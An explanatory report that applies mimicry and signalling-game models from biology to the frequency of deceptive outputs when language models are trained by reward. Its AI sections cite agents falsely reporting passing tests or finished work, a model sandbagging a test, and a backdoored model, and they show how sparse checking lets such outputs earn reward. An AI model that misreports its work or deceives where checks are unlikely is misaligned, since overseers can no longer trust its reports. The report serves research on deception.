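# Mimicry models and the frequency of deceptive outputs in language model training

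## Deceptive signals in animals and in language models

Mimicry models describe mathematically how a misleading signal can persist alongside the honest signal it copies. Biologists built them to study harmless animals that have the warning colours of dangerous ones. The colours protect the harmless animals only while predators meet enough dangerous ones to keep avoiding animals with those colours. A similar problem arises in training language models. A model is rewarded when a human or automatic evaluator scores its output well, and some outputs score well because they mislead the evaluator. How common such outputs become, and how many go undetected, may depend on the same few quantities that determine the number of mimics.

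Hoverflies have no sting, but many species have the black and yellow colouring of wasps, with a resemblance that ranges from near perfect to very rough. *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli* (Taylor, Watson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such a resemblance protects an insect from birds. The researchers fixed printed insects to the lids of small dishes in a Cambridge wood, where wild great tits came to feed. Dishes with a plain fly on the lid held a mealworm, and dishes with a wasp were empty. After three weeks, 88% of the first fifteen dishes the birds opened at each feeder were fly dishes. The researchers then added blends of fly and wasp, all with mealworms underneath. The birds tended to open the more wasp-like blends later, although the food was the same. With about ten days of practice, they learned to tell even the closest blends from the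 wasp. The resemblance gave real but incomplete protection, though a bird that mistook a wasp for a fly found only an empty dish, whereas a wild wasp might have stung it.

An example in *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents (language models that act through software tools), comes close to this. An agent reports "All tests passing" on a piece of code and declares the system ready for release, but the faulty function is unchanged and a hidden test fails. The visible tests only import the code and run it on an empty input, so they never reach the fault. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' closing reports with the logs of their work and found a similar case in a run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the final file differed from every version it had run.

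In the check of completion claims in *AgentSWE*, all nine reports that lacked support in the record claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. A mimicry model would predict this pattern, since copying a signal that earns nothing brings no benefit. Unsupported claims of completion can also be rare. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave fourteen set-ups of coding agents small repositories that each contained a tempting shortcut. In twelve runs, most set-ups never both took the shortcut and reported the job as done. The two command-line products that did so, Codex and Gemini CLI, did it twice.

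### Deception without intent

Biologists and economists describe both cases as signalling games. A sender has a hidden property, such as being poisonous, and emits a signal, which is anything the other party can observe and respond to. A receiver sees the signal but not the property and chooses an action. The payoffs to both depend on the combination of property and action. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* (Casey, Massey and Mishra, 2020) treats the receiver as a predator that must attack or avoid. In Batesian mimicry, named after the naturalist Henry Walter Bates, a harmless sender emits the signal of a harmful one, the model species. The mimic gains, the predator loses a meal, and the model species also loses, because each mimic makes the signal less reliable. The payoff of mimicry therefore depends on how common it is, which is called frequency dependence.

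Biologists define deception by what a signal does and why it persists, so a hoverfly can deceive a bird without intending to. Birch (2019), in *Altruistic Deception*, gives the example of the fork-tailed drongo, an African bird whose false alarm calls scare meerkats off their prey, which the drongo then steals. The drongo may not be thinking about the meerkats' beliefs, but its calls misinform them, and natural selection has presumably preserved the calls because of how the meerkats respond.

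*When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (Taylor and Bergen, 2025) adopts a definition of deception that Robert Mitchell wrote for animals in 1986. Under this definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers something, Y, from a sender that stands to benefit, and acts appropriately toward Y because Y means X, but X is untrue. Taylor and Bergen left out intent because researchers have not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

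Birch objects to a definition closely related to this one, which requires only that the receiver's response be appropriate *if* Y means X. Fleeing from an alarm call would also be appropriate if the call meant that a truck full of poachers was coming, but the absence of poachers does not make the call deceptive. This is a serious difficulty for animal signals, since somebody has to decide what a call means. It is less serious for a sentence such as "all tests pass", because the language fixes its meaning, but it also arises for vaguer signals, such as a confident tone.

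Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a survey subtitled *Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, also start from animal signalling and also leave out intent. On their formal definition a signal is deceptive under three conditions:

1. The receiver's action brings the signaller an actual or potential gain.
2. The action is a rational response to what the receiver believes.
3. That belief departs from what the *signaller* believes, whether or not it is false of the world.

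The third condition differs from Mitchell's definition. Suppose a language model reports a passing test because it has misread the output of the test program. Under Mitchell's definition the report can be deceptive, since it is untrue and brings a benefit. Under the survey's definition it is not deceptive, because sender and receiver share the same mistaken belief. The survey's definition therefore doesn't require intent, but it still depends on what the language model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that facts about such beliefs are hard to establish for current systems and may even be underdetermined. Mitchell's condition is more practical for work on frequencies, which needs countable cases, because comparing a report with a log is much easier than establishing what a model believes.

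This definition also counts some honest errors as deception. The survey's discussion of hallucination, the production of plausible but unfounded content, suggests a way to exclude them. A false output behaves like a strategy if it becomes more likely as its payoff rises, recurs in similar contexts, and works through the receiver's belief. Birch similarly requires that selection has maintained the sender's strategy at least partly because of the receiver's response. Applied to training, these conditions give a definition suited to the comparison with mimicry, in which a deceptive output is one that induces a false belief and earns reward because it does, whether or not anything intended it. An invented citation that happens to please one rater is an error, but invented citations become deceptive outputs if training makes them more common because raters keep believing them.

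Saying that a receiver has a "belief" need not imply that it has a mind, either. Birch reports that the philosopher Brian Skyrms proposed describing only how probable each state of the world is, given the signal. A signal misinforms when it raises the probability of a state that does not hold. This definition works whether the receiver is a bird or a grading program.

### Levels of deception

The functional definition covers both a stick insect and a poker player, which is too broad for some purposes. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of levels of deception that Mitchell proposed for animals. Passive deception is built into the sender, as with a stick insect that cannot stop looking like a twig. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but needs only instinct or habit. An opossum plays dead when threatened, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden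 before. Mitchell separated innate responses from learned ones, but Smith and colleagues merge them because the distinction has no obvious meaning for a language model. Their AI example of conditioned deception is a language model that its developers fine-tuned to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. Complex or tactical deception is an action taken because of its effect on another's mind, as when a poker player bluffs, or when an AI system underperforms on a test because it reasons that a poor result will get it deployed.

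Smith and colleagues suggest telling the dog's habit from a tactic by watching what it does when the owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, habit is the better explanation. Taylor and Bergen ran a similar test on 18 language models. Each model played simple two-player games for points and could send the other player a message about its own choice. A lie could win points in some conditions but not in others, where the players' interests coincided, nothing was at stake, or the other player had already moved. Every model misstated its choice in at least some conditions, and the models generally did so more often when a lie could win points. This is evidence against a blanket habit of lying, but it does not establish that the models lied tactically, since a competitive table of points could itself be the cue for a learned response.

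It is unclear which level of deception false reports of finished work belong to. *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats them as a form of "task gaming", behaviour that only looks like completing a task, and considers whether a crude heuristic or a mistaken attempt to do what the user wanted could explain it. Mimicry models apply whatever the explanation, because they contain only frequencies and payoffs. The level still matters because a tactical deceiver can choose to deceive where it expects no check, which makes the average rate of checking a poor guide to the risk that a given deceptive output will be caught.

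### Training by reward

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then adjust it by reinforcement learning. The model is treated as a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability. For each of many tasks, the training program samples several outputs from the policy, and an evaluator scores each one. The evaluator may be a person, a second language model, or a program that runs tests. The training program then changes the policy's parameters so that outputs with above-average scores become more probable and the rest less so. In the simplest algorithms, each sampled output's contribution to the change is proportional to its score minus the average.

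Suppose a language model makes sixteen attempts to repair a program. Twelve succeed and report success, three fail and admit it, and one fails but reports success. If a grader reads only the reports and gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the average score is 13/16, or about 0.81. The false report scores 0.19 above average, the same as each real repair, while each honest admission scores 0.81 below. The training update therefore makes false reports more likely and honest admissions less likely. If the grader reruns the tests instead, the average falls to 0.75 and the false report scores 0.75 below it. Neither grading method scores honesty directly, so the difference comes entirely from what the grader checks.

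The evaluator is the receiver in the signalling game. Chen and colleagues explicitly allow an evaluation system to play that role.

| Mimicry | Training by reward | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Model species (wasp) | Honest outputs: the work is good and the report is true | Wasps and hoverflies breed separately; one policy produces all the outputs |
| Mimic (hoverfly) | Deceptive outputs | A hoverfly cannot shed its stripes; the same prompt can draw an honest or a deceptive output |
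| Warning colours | Whatever the evaluator rewards on sight, such as "all tests pass" | Words have a fixed meaning; colours acquire theirs from the predator's experience |
| Predator | Evaluator | Predators learn from what they eat; a grading program may stay the same throughout |
| Leaving the prey alone | Giving full reward without a close look | None of importance |
| Tasting | Checking: rerunning tests, reading logs | Tasting can injure good and bad prey alike; a check by itself does the output no harm |
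| Poisoning | The cost of wrongly rejecting good work | A poisoned bird feels it at once; a wrongly rejected output may go unnoticed |
| Death of a mimic | A low score or penalty for deception once caught | The developer chooses the size of the penalty |
| Reproduction | A rise in an output's probability | The update also changes the probability of outputs that nobody sampled |

When a bird bites a striped insect, the bite is an inspection, a punishment, and a risk to the bird. In training, developers can change inspection and punishment separately. They can check more often without punishing harder, or make each check more accurate without checking more often. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) cites a recommendation by Hasan and Biswas to tie agents' status reports to command records, file changes and the state of the environment. That would improve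 the quality of each check without changing how often checks happen. The formulas for checks and penalties therefore need more separate terms than the predator's decision rule.

The more serious difference is that predators learn, while a grading program with fixed rules does not. Mimicry becomes less effective as it spreads because predators that keep finding edible prey with warning colours stop avoiding those colours. If a grader always checks one output in ten, a deceptive output earns the same reward on average whether such outputs are one in a thousand or one in two. The reward depends on the frequency of deception only if something on the evaluator's side responds to it, for instance if developers notice false reports and check more outputs or retrain the grader.

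### One policy, two kinds of output

Wasps and hoverflies are also a misleading analogy because they reproduce separately and their numbers rise and fall separately. Automimicry is a closer one. In automimicry, undefended individuals share the warning signal of defended members of their own species. According to the review *Diversity in warning coloration*, some individuals in warningly coloured populations carry little or no toxin, and their presence weakens the signal for the rest much as Batesian mimics do. The butterfly *Heliconius erato* is a probable example. *Evolutionary and ecological processes influencing chemical defense variation* found that its stores of cyanogens, compounds that release cyanide, vary between individuals and that part of this variation is genetic. This is consistent with selection that keeps both poorly defended and well-defended butterflies in the population.

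The reason for expecting cheats among defended animals also applies well to language models. *Intragroup and intragenomic conflict over chemical defense against predators* gives two conditions for cheating. Defence burdens the individual, and predators cannot readily tell which individuals are defended without sampling them, which burdens the predator. Similarly, a language model can report a working repair more easily than it can produce one, and an evaluator who reads only the report cannot tell whether the repair works.

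In *Hypotheses for the Adaptive Maintenance of Phenotypic Polymorphisms*, Falk, Webster and Rubenstein (2026) stress that a mimic's success depends on the ratio of mimics to the animals they copy, not the ratio of mimics to other forms of their own species. In automimicry these ratios are the same, because the copied animals are the other form. The same is true of a language model's policy if every output is either honest or deceptive. If a fraction *x* of outputs is deceptive, the honest share is 1 − *x*. A mathematical model of Batesian mimicry has to treat the number of copied animals, such as wasps, as an outside input. Language model training sets both shares, so a penalty applied to honest outputs by mistake can raise the deceptive share even if deceptive outputs are rewarded no more than before.

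The analogy with butterfly mimicry is limited, partly because defended and undefended butterflies are different individuals, whereas a single language model can produce both honest and deceptive outputs. These outputs depend on the same parameters, so a training update that discourages one false report may also discourage similar reports on other tasks, including true ones. Inheritance in butterflies has no close counterpart to this effect.

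Published work on the transfer from biology to AI has mainly borrowed concepts. Chen and colleagues took a definition from animal signalling, Smith and colleagues took a scale of levels, and Taylor and Bergen took a definition and a type of game. Casey and colleagues simulated the spread of mimics, but applied the results to viruses and human society, not to language models. Few published works apply the frequency equations to training under partial checks. Formulas in the sections below that have no named source were calculated for this report from the correspondences in the table, and they hold for language models only as far as those correspondences do.

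## How the share of mimics limits the protection that mimicry gives

### The predator's threshold

The simplest mathematical treatment of mimicry has a predator that cannot tell a mimic from the model species by sight. Suppose that a bird meets an insect with black and yellow stripes. A fraction *m* of the insects with these stripes are harmless mimics, and the rest are wasps. The bird gains *b* by eating a mimic and loses *h* by attacking a wasp, and leaving the insect alone costs it nothing. On average, an attack brings the bird

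*m* × *b* − (1 − *m*) × *h*

and attacking pays when this is above zero, which is when

*m* > *h* / (*b* + *h*).

If a sting is four times as bad as a hoverfly is good (*b* = 1, *h* = 4), the threshold is 4/5. There can be nearly four hoverflies for every wasp, and the bird still does best to leave all striped insects alone. If the model species tastes only mildly unpleasant (*h* = 0.25), the threshold is 0.25/1.25, or 20%, and the stripes stop working once there is more than one mimic for every four members of the model species. Biologists often say that Batesian mimics have to be rare, which in this calculation means below a threshold that depends on *b* and *h* and can be well above half.

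The same rule applies to an evaluator who must accept or reject an output that reports success without time to examine it. Here *b* is the benefit of rejecting a deceptive output and *h* is the harm of rejecting an honest one. An evaluator who considers the harm four times as large as the benefit does best to accept every report of success until 80% of them are false. The fraction *m* covers only outputs with the rewarded signal, while the deceptive share *x* is a fraction of all outputs. In the earlier example of sixteen repair attempts, one report was false, so *x* was 1/16, but *m* was 1/13 because three of the outputs admitted failure.

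### Where the mimic share settles

Mimics become more common only if they survive better than undisguised members of their own species. Suppose birds eat 60% of the undisguised insects in a season. They eat almost no mimics when mimics are very rare, and the fraction they eat rises in proportion to *m*, reaching 60% when every striped insect is a mimic. Being eaten less then raises a mimic's survival by 0.6 × (1 − *m*). Producing the disguise also lowers survival, perhaps because the insect has to use food to make pigment. If it lowers survival by 0.12, mimics do better than undisguised insects while *m* is below 80% and worse above it, so the share settles at 80%. If it lowers survival by 0.3, the share settles at 50%.

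The penalty for carrying the disguise affects the share of mimics here because the birds respond gradually. If every bird applied the attack threshold exactly, the mimics' advantage would vanish abruptly at *h*/(*b* + *h*), and their share would settle there for any penalty between 0 and 0.6. At the threshold, a bird does equally well by attacking or abstaining. The balance then requires birds to eat just enough mimics to cancel the mimics' net advantage, which is 48% of them if the penalty is 0.12. A larger penalty would lead to fewer attacks but would leave the share of mimics unchanged.

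Falk and colleagues report that some female white-necked jacobins, a species of hummingbird, have the plumage of the more aggressive males. Other hummingbirds harass these females less, so they get more nectar, but their bright plumage attracts predators when they nest. Both kinds of female persist because the feeding advantage declines as more females look like males. The nesting cost could not maintain both kinds by itself, because it does not depend on their number. In many other species every individual is a mimic. This can happen if the model species is so common that the advantage of mimicry still exceeds its cost.

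Experiments support the prediction that mimics lose protection as they become more common. Brower (1960) fed starlings on mealworms, some of which she had dipped in bitter quinine. Falk and colleagues report that almost all the palatable mimics survived when they were a small fraction of the prey, and that fewer survived as the fraction rose. Finkbeiner, Salazar and colleagues (2018), in *Frequency dependence shapes the adaptive landscape of imperfect Batesian mimicry*, cite a similar result with toads and frogs, which ate fewer mimics when more honeybees were present. They also cite a field study by Pfennig and colleagues (2001), who put out replicas of kingsnakes, harmless snakes with the bands of venomous coral snakes. Carnivores attacked the replicas more in places without coral snakes. This is good evidence that the model species has to be present, but the study compared only presence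 with absence, so it cannot locate a threshold.

Finkbeiner and colleagues compared two sites where the model species was present but differed in abundance. They studied two nearly identical tropical butterflies, *Adelpha iphiclus* and *Adelpha serpa*. Researchers presume that *iphiclus* is distasteful, because its caterpillars feed on plants that probably contain toxins, and that *serpa* is its palatable mimic. The two species were about equally common at a site in Costa Rica, while *iphiclus* was much more common at a site in Ecuador. The team put 500 paper replicas of each species in the forest at each site for four days, with soft plasticine bodies that preserved beak marks. Because the number of replicas was the same at both sites, any difference in the birds' behaviour had to come from something else, such as what the birds had learned from live butterflies.

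In Costa Rica, birds attacked 56 replicas of the mimic and 30 of the model species, a statistically significant difference. They attacked a palatable control butterfly 52 times, about as often as the mimic. In Ecuador they attacked 9 replicas of the mimic, 10 of the model species and 17 of the control. This fits frequency dependence, but the Ecuadorian numbers are small. If the birds there had preferred the mimic by the same 56 to 30, it would still have received 9 or fewer of the 19 attacks about one time in twelve. The two sites also differ in many ways besides the ratio of mimics to models.

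### Telling mimics from the model species

The Costa Rican birds also attacked the mimic almost twice as often as the species it mimics, which the simple threshold rule does not allow. A bird that cannot tell the two butterflies apart would attack both at the same rate, whatever their shares. These birds must have seen a difference, probably in the white band on the wings, where the two species reflect light slightly differently.

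Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions from uncertain evidence, covers predators that can partly tell prey apart. Let *z* measure how far an insect's appearance is from that of the average wasp. Wasps vary around *z* = 0 and mimics around *z* = *d*, and both kinds have a normal, bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of 1. The two bells overlap, so an insect at a given *z* could be either. If *W*(*z*) is the relative frequency of that appearance among wasps and *M*(*z*) its relative frequency among mimics, attacking pays when

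*m* × *b* × *M*(*z*) > (1 − *m*) × *h* × *W*(*z*).

Dividing both sides by *W*(*z*) and taking logarithms turns this into a cut-off. The bird should attack insects with *z* above

*d*/2 + (1/*d*) × ln[(1 − *m*)*h* / (*m* × *b*)].

The first term is the midpoint between the average wasp and the average mimic. The second moves the cut-off towards the mimics when wasps are common or their stings are bad, which makes the bird more cautious. The table gives results for mimics that differ from wasps by two standard deviations (*d* = 2), with *b* = 1.

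| Mimic share *m* | Harm *h* | Cut-off | Mimics left alone | Wasps attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.31 | 5% | 38% |
| 50% | 4 | 1.69 | 38% | 5% |
| 50% | 20 | 2.50 | 69% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 4 | 2.39 | 65% | 0.9% |
| 80% | 4 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |

With a harm of 4, protection falls gradually from 65% to 38% to 16% as the mimic share rises from 20% to 50% to 80%, and it no longer collapses at a particular share. A bird that can partly tell mimics from wasps also attacks some mimics when their share is well below the simple threshold of 80%. When mimics are a fifth of the striped insects, it eats about a third of the mimics it meets, because some look so little like wasps that the risk is worth taking.

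Taylor and colleagues interpret the great tits' responses to their printed insects this way, and note that the best response should be more cautious when the model species is more common or more harmful. Their experiment could not test the effect of harm, because the printed wasps had no sting.

### Why poor mimics survive

Gilbert (2005) points out that most mimicry is rather poor, even though predators punish poor resemblance. He calls a mimic imperfect when people can easily see that it differs from the species it seems to copy. One explanation, based on signal detection, is the relaxed selection hypothesis. When the model species is very harmful, predators avoid even insects that look only somewhat like it, so a mimic gains little by resembling it more closely.

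The cut-offs in the table show how large this effect can be. Suppose a few mimics appear that differ from wasps by only one unit in average appearance, and evolution then makes them identical to wasps. Their chance of being spared rises from 24% to 62% if the harm is 0.25, but only from 93% to 99% if the harm is 20. A small disadvantage of better mimicry could outweigh a gain of six percentage points.

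Pike and Burman (2023), in *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, tested the hypothesis on 30 staff and students at the University of Lincoln. Each participant saw a series of 30 small rectangles of blue and yellow pixels and chose whether to "attack" or skip each one. In rectangles representing the model species, each pixel was equally likely to be blue or yellow. In those representing mimics, the chance of blue ranged from 20% to 80%, so some looked almost the same as the model species and others were plainly bluer or yellower. Attacking a mimic earned a point, while attacking the model species lost a point and triggered a wristband. In half the conditions the wristband gave a mild electric shock, about as strong as the static shock from a car door, and in the other half it gave a harmless vibration.

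Participants in the shock condition skipped mimics that looked less like the model species. The average distance of skipped mimics from the model pattern was 0.056 greater than in the other condition, on a scale from 0 to 0.3. Participants in the shock condition also took longer to attack rectangles close to the model pattern. The researchers also predicted that the shock would make participants better at avoiding the model species itself, but the improvement was not significant. Participants in both conditions already avoided it 93% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The effect on mimics is therefore the main support for the hypothesis. It comes from people who knew the rules and had studied labelled examples, so the experiment tests how people weigh a known risk and provides little evidence about how a predator learns one.

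Evidence from animals is weaker. Lindström, Alatalo and Mappes (1997), in *Imperfect Batesian mimicry*, varied how common and how distasteful the model species was. According to Pike and Burman, the predators were great tits, and the prey were bitter with a weak or strong dose of chloroquine. The more distasteful model species survived better. Its mimics also seemed to, but the difference was not statistically significant. Pike and Burman also cite a study of salamanders that found no link between the model species' toxicity and how closely its mimics resembled it. They suggest that bitter food may be too mild a punishment to show the effect, since birds tolerate bitter prey and a wasp sting is much worse.

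A mimic might also be a compromise between several model species. Taylor and colleagues tested this by training wild tits to avoid either one kind of printed wasp or two. If compromise helps, an insect halfway between two wasps should have more protection than one equally far from one wasp but further from the other. The researchers found no such benefit across 5,987 presentations. They also found that crab spiders and mantises were worse than birds at telling mimics from wasps, so a mimic that looks poor to a bird or a person may be good enough for the predators that matter most to it.

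These results suggest that how good a deceptive output has to be depends on more than the evaluator's ability to spot it. A receiver that can tell close copies from the real thing may not do so when mistakes have serious consequences. By the same reasoning, a grader that strongly avoids rejecting good work should accept outputs that only loosely resemble it.

### Tasting before eating

So far the predator has had to eat an insect or leave it, but many birds can also peck at the prey and taste it before deciding. Biologists call this taste sampling, and it corresponds to a check in training. Suppose the time and discomfort of tasting reduce the bird's gain by *k*, and tasting always reveals whether the prey is defended. A bird that tastes first gains *m* × *b* − *k* on average. This is better than leaving the prey alone when *m* is above *k*/*b*, and better than eating it without tasting when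 *m* is below 1 − *k*/*h*.

With *b* = 1, *h* = 4 and *k* = 0.2, tasting is the bird's best choice when the mimic share is between 20% and 95%. Without tasting, the bird would leave all striped prey alone up to a mimic share of 80%, so the option to taste lowers the limit of full protection from 80% to 20%. Below 20%, too few prey are edible to make tasting worthwhile. Above 95%, so few are bitter that the bird does better to eat them all without tasting.

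*Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* (He, Pagani-Núñez and colleagues, 2022) tested this pattern with 4,800 mealworms at 12 sites, six in the subtropical Chinese city of Nanning and six in the colder Japanese city of Kyoto. The researchers injected some mealworms with quinine, as models, and others with water, as mimics. Both kinds lay on small squares of the same colour, and the share of mimics among them was 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, depending on the site. Nearby squares of another colour always held undefended mealworms, so that the birds could learn to associate a colour with its contents. The researchers counted a taste rejection when a bird attacked a mealworm but left part of it.

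In both cities, taste rejections were most common at mimic shares of 0.4 and 0.6. This matched the prediction of He and colleagues, since a bird is least certain about a given mealworm when about half of them are bitter. But the pattern could also arise if birds always tasted with the same care. They have few mealworms to reject at a low mimic share, because they attack few, and at a high share, because few are bitter. If the attack rate rose in proportion to the mimic share *m*, rejections would be proportional to *m* × (1 − *m*), which peaks at 0.5.

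The share of *attacked* mealworms that the birds rejected distinguishes the two explanations better, and it differed between the cities. In Nanning it was highest when there were no mimics and fell steadily as mimics became more common, as would happen if birds tasted everything they attacked and rejected whatever was bitter. In Kyoto it peaked at intermediate shares of mimics, as the uncertainty hypothesis predicts. Birds there attacked almost all the prey, even when most of it was bitter, and they often finished it. He and colleagues suggest that the short, cold days made the Kyoto birds hungrier. The Kyoto result is better evidence that birds adjust how often they check, but each mimic share occurred at only one site in each city, so differences between parks could have contributed to the pattern. Such differences are less likely to have produced the same overall peak in both cities.

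Tasting probably injures mimics more than it injures the model species. He and colleagues cite earlier work in which birds often released defended prey alive after tasting it, and ate more of the mimics. Defended insects also tend to be tougher.

### The ratio or the number

All the calculations above depend on the ratio of mimics to the model species. Honma, Takakura and Nishida (2008), in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, argue that protection usually depends on the number of defended animals, and that mimics often do them no harm. They simulated 5,000 predators, each of which kept a running estimate of the striped prey's value. A bad meal lowered the estimate and a good one raised it. As the predator forgot, the estimate drifted back up. The predator attacked striped prey only when the estimate was at least as high as the value of the other food around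 it.

When other food was plentiful and as good as the mimics, adding mimics did not increase attacks on the model species. A simplified version of the simulation shows why. Suppose that one bad meal makes a bird avoid striped prey for 40 time steps, and that the bird meets a wasp in a fraction *D* of time steps. Once the bird starts attacking again, it takes 1/*D* steps on average to meet the next wasp. It is therefore willing to attack for 1/(1 + 40*D*) of the time, which is 20% if *D* is 0.1 and 11% if *D* is 0.2. The number of mimics does not affect this fraction, because a bird that is avoiding striped prey never finds out that mimics are edible, and a bird that is attacking them will continue until it meets a wasp anyway.

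The share of mimics matters again when other food is scarce, because the predator then accepts worse prey and one bad meal may not stop it. In the simulation, wasps had a value of 0.2, the best mimics had a value of 0.8, and each meal moved the predator's estimate halfway to the value of the latest prey. A hungry predator that attacks anything worth at least 0.4 would lower its estimate from 0.8 to 0.5 after one wasp and continue attacking. A second wasp straight after would lower the estimate to 0.35 and stop it. But if it ate a mimic in between, the estimate would rise to 0.65 and the second wasp would lower it only to 0.425. The predator's behaviour now depends on how often it eats a mimic between wasps, which depends on the ratio of mimics to wasps.

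The attack threshold also rises when other food is available. If a bird could gain *v* by spending the same effort on other prey, attacking pays only when *m* is above (*h* + *v*)/(*b* + *h*). With *b* = 1 and *h* = 4, the threshold rises from 80% when *v* is 0 to 90% when *v* is 0.5. It reaches 100% when *v* is 1, because a bird has no reason to risk attacking a striped insect if a plain one of the same value is just as easy to get. The only attacks then come from birds that are still learning or have forgotten, and the number of wasps limits those attacks.

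Honma and colleagues also criticise the usual way of testing frequency dependence. Many experiments hold the total number of prey constant, so each extra mimic replaces a member of the model species. Attacks then rise, but it is unclear whether the extra mimics or the missing defended prey are the cause. When they ran their simulation with a constant total, more mimics led to more attacks on the model species, even under conditions where mimics had been harmless before. The experiment by He and colleagues has the same limitation, since every patch held ten prey of the mixed type. Honma and colleagues cite an experiment that held the number of defended prey constant and supplied enough other food. Adding palatable mimics in that experiment did not increase the birds' attacks.

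Evidence on alternative food supports the same conclusion. Lindström, Alatalo and colleagues (2004), in *The effect of alternative prey on the dynamics of imperfect Batesian and Müllerian mimicries*, found that birds eliminated imperfect mimics when other prey was scarce, but that selection against them was weaker when other prey was abundant. A scarcity of other prey may also explain the heavy attacks on bitter mealworms in Kyoto.

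Cases where mimics greatly outnumber the model species can test the ratio rule, but the best field evidence is ambiguous. The swallowtail butterfly *Papilio polytes* has a female form that resembles the toxic *Pachliopta aristolochiae*. *Experimental field tests of Batesian mimicry in the swallowtail butterfly Papilio polytes* (Palmer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) cites surveys in Singapore that found roughly 10 to 17 *P. polytes* for every toxic butterfly. Males and some females are not mimics, so the ratio of mimics to toxic butterflies is lower. If a quarter of the population were mimetic females, mimics would still make up 71% to 81% of the butterflies with the warning pattern. That share would exceed the threshold for a mildly unpleasant model species but could fall below it for a very harmful one.

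Palmer and colleagues first put out 1,792 stationary paper replicas. Birds attacked fewer than 2% of them, with no significant difference between mimics, non-mimics and the toxic species. The researchers then mounted replicas on springs and attached live mealworms. Birds attacked 24 of 60 mimics and 34 of 60 non-mimics, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.068). Nobody had recorded the toxic butterfly at two of the four sites in this second test, yet birds still attacked somewhat fewer mimics than non-mimics there. With 30 replicas of each kind across those two sites, this could easily be chance. The birds could also have learned elsewhere to avoid the pattern or inherited an aversion to it.

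The ratio should therefore matter most when predators have little else to eat, and the number of defended animals should matter most when predators have plenty of other food and sometimes forget what they have learned. Most training by reward is closer to the first case, because an evaluator has to score every output and cannot skip doubtful ones to look for better outputs. The exception would be a training program that discards any output the evaluator is unsure about and samples another, which would raise the threshold as plentiful prey does.

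## How honest and deceptive signals coexist in one signalling system

Many animals deceive members of their own species with the same signal that honest individuals use. For example, a weak male may make a strong male's threat display. According to a simple argument, this cannot last. If lying is common, receivers should ignore the signal, and if they ignore it, nobody should bother to send it. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013) summarise this argument in *Communication and Common Interest* and then look for ways around it.

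A signal can be worth heeding without always being true. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, describe dishonest signals as "parasitic on honest signals". A bluff works only because enough other senders are honest to make calling it risky. Deceptive signals can become common without destroying the honest signalling they depend on, and game theory can be used to work out how common.

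### A courtship game with false signals

Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao (2017), in *Content in Simple Signalling Systems*, describe a game small enough to solve by hand. Males are of high or low quality, and only the male knows which he is. He can display or do nothing. Displaying reduces his payoff by 1/4 if his quality is high and by 1/2 if it is low. The female sees whether he displays but not his quality, and she either mates with him or declines. The male gains 2 if she mates and 1 if she declines. The female gains 2 from mating with a high-quality male, 0 from mating with a low-quality male and 1 from declining, because she will have other chances to mate. The paper's figures imply that a quarter of the males are high quality.

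1. Complete honesty is not stable. If only high-quality males displayed, females would accept every male who did. A low-quality male could then get 2 − 1/2 = 1.5 by displaying, against 1 for doing nothing, so low-quality males would start to display.
2. Displays by all males are not stable either. Only a quarter of displaying males would then be of high quality, and accepting one would bring a female 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 on average. She would do better to decline, and low-quality males would be paying for a display that no longer worked.
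3. The balance lies where a female does equally well by accepting or declining. This requires half of the displaying males to be of high quality, since 2 × 1/2 = 1. High-quality males are a quarter of all males and all of them display, so another quarter must display falsely. That is a third of the low-quality males.
4. Low-quality males must also do equally well either way. If females accept a displaying male with probability *a*, he gets 1 + *a* − 1/2 on average, which equals 1 when *a* is 1/2. A high-quality male then gets 1.25 by displaying, so he always does.

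Among twelve males, three are of high quality and display, three are of low quality and display, and six do not display. Females accept half of the six who display. This is a hybrid equilibrium, a stable state in which some senders sometimes deceive and receivers sometimes believe them.

Shea and colleagues define a signal's meaning by the situation that gives both sides a reason to continue with the signal. A female and a male both do better than they would without signalling only when she accepts a high-quality male, so the display means "high quality" even though it is wrong half the time. A low-quality male's display is therefore false, but they call it deception only when the female accepts him, and attempted deception when she declines. In some games with costly signals, both sides are worse off than they would be without signalling, and the definition then assigns the signal no meaning.

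A signal can also mislead by being vague. Shea and colleagues describe a sender who uses one signal for two situations because it dislikes how the receiver would respond to each if it could tell them apart. The receiver instead picks an action that works fairly well in both. Skyrms counted this as deception, but Shea and colleagues call it withholding information, because the signal is true and the receiver still does better than it would with no signal. By the same reasoning, a coding agent's report that the program "mostly works" could be unhelpful without being deceptive.

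### Who gains from the signal

In the courtship game a quarter of all males deceive, and half of all displays are false. Deception doesn't have to be rare to be stable. More generally, suppose that a receiver gains *G* by accepting an honest signal and loses *L* by accepting a false one, both compared with declining. The two choices are equally good when the false share of signals is

*G* / (*G* + *L*).

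In the courtship game both *G* and *L* are 1, so the false share is one half. If *L* were 0.25, the false share would be 80%. The same comparison gives the predator's attack threshold, with attacking in place of declining. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* applies this logic to the alarm calls of wild capuchin monkeys. Ignoring a real alarm can be fatal and fleeing from a false one does little harm, so a high rate of false alarms can be stable.

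The formula also shows that the false signals are parasitic, in the sense that each honest signal supports *G*/*L* false ones. More honest signalling therefore allows more deception. If *G* equals *L*, for example, 5% of males would display falsely when 5% were of high quality, and 20% would when 20% were.

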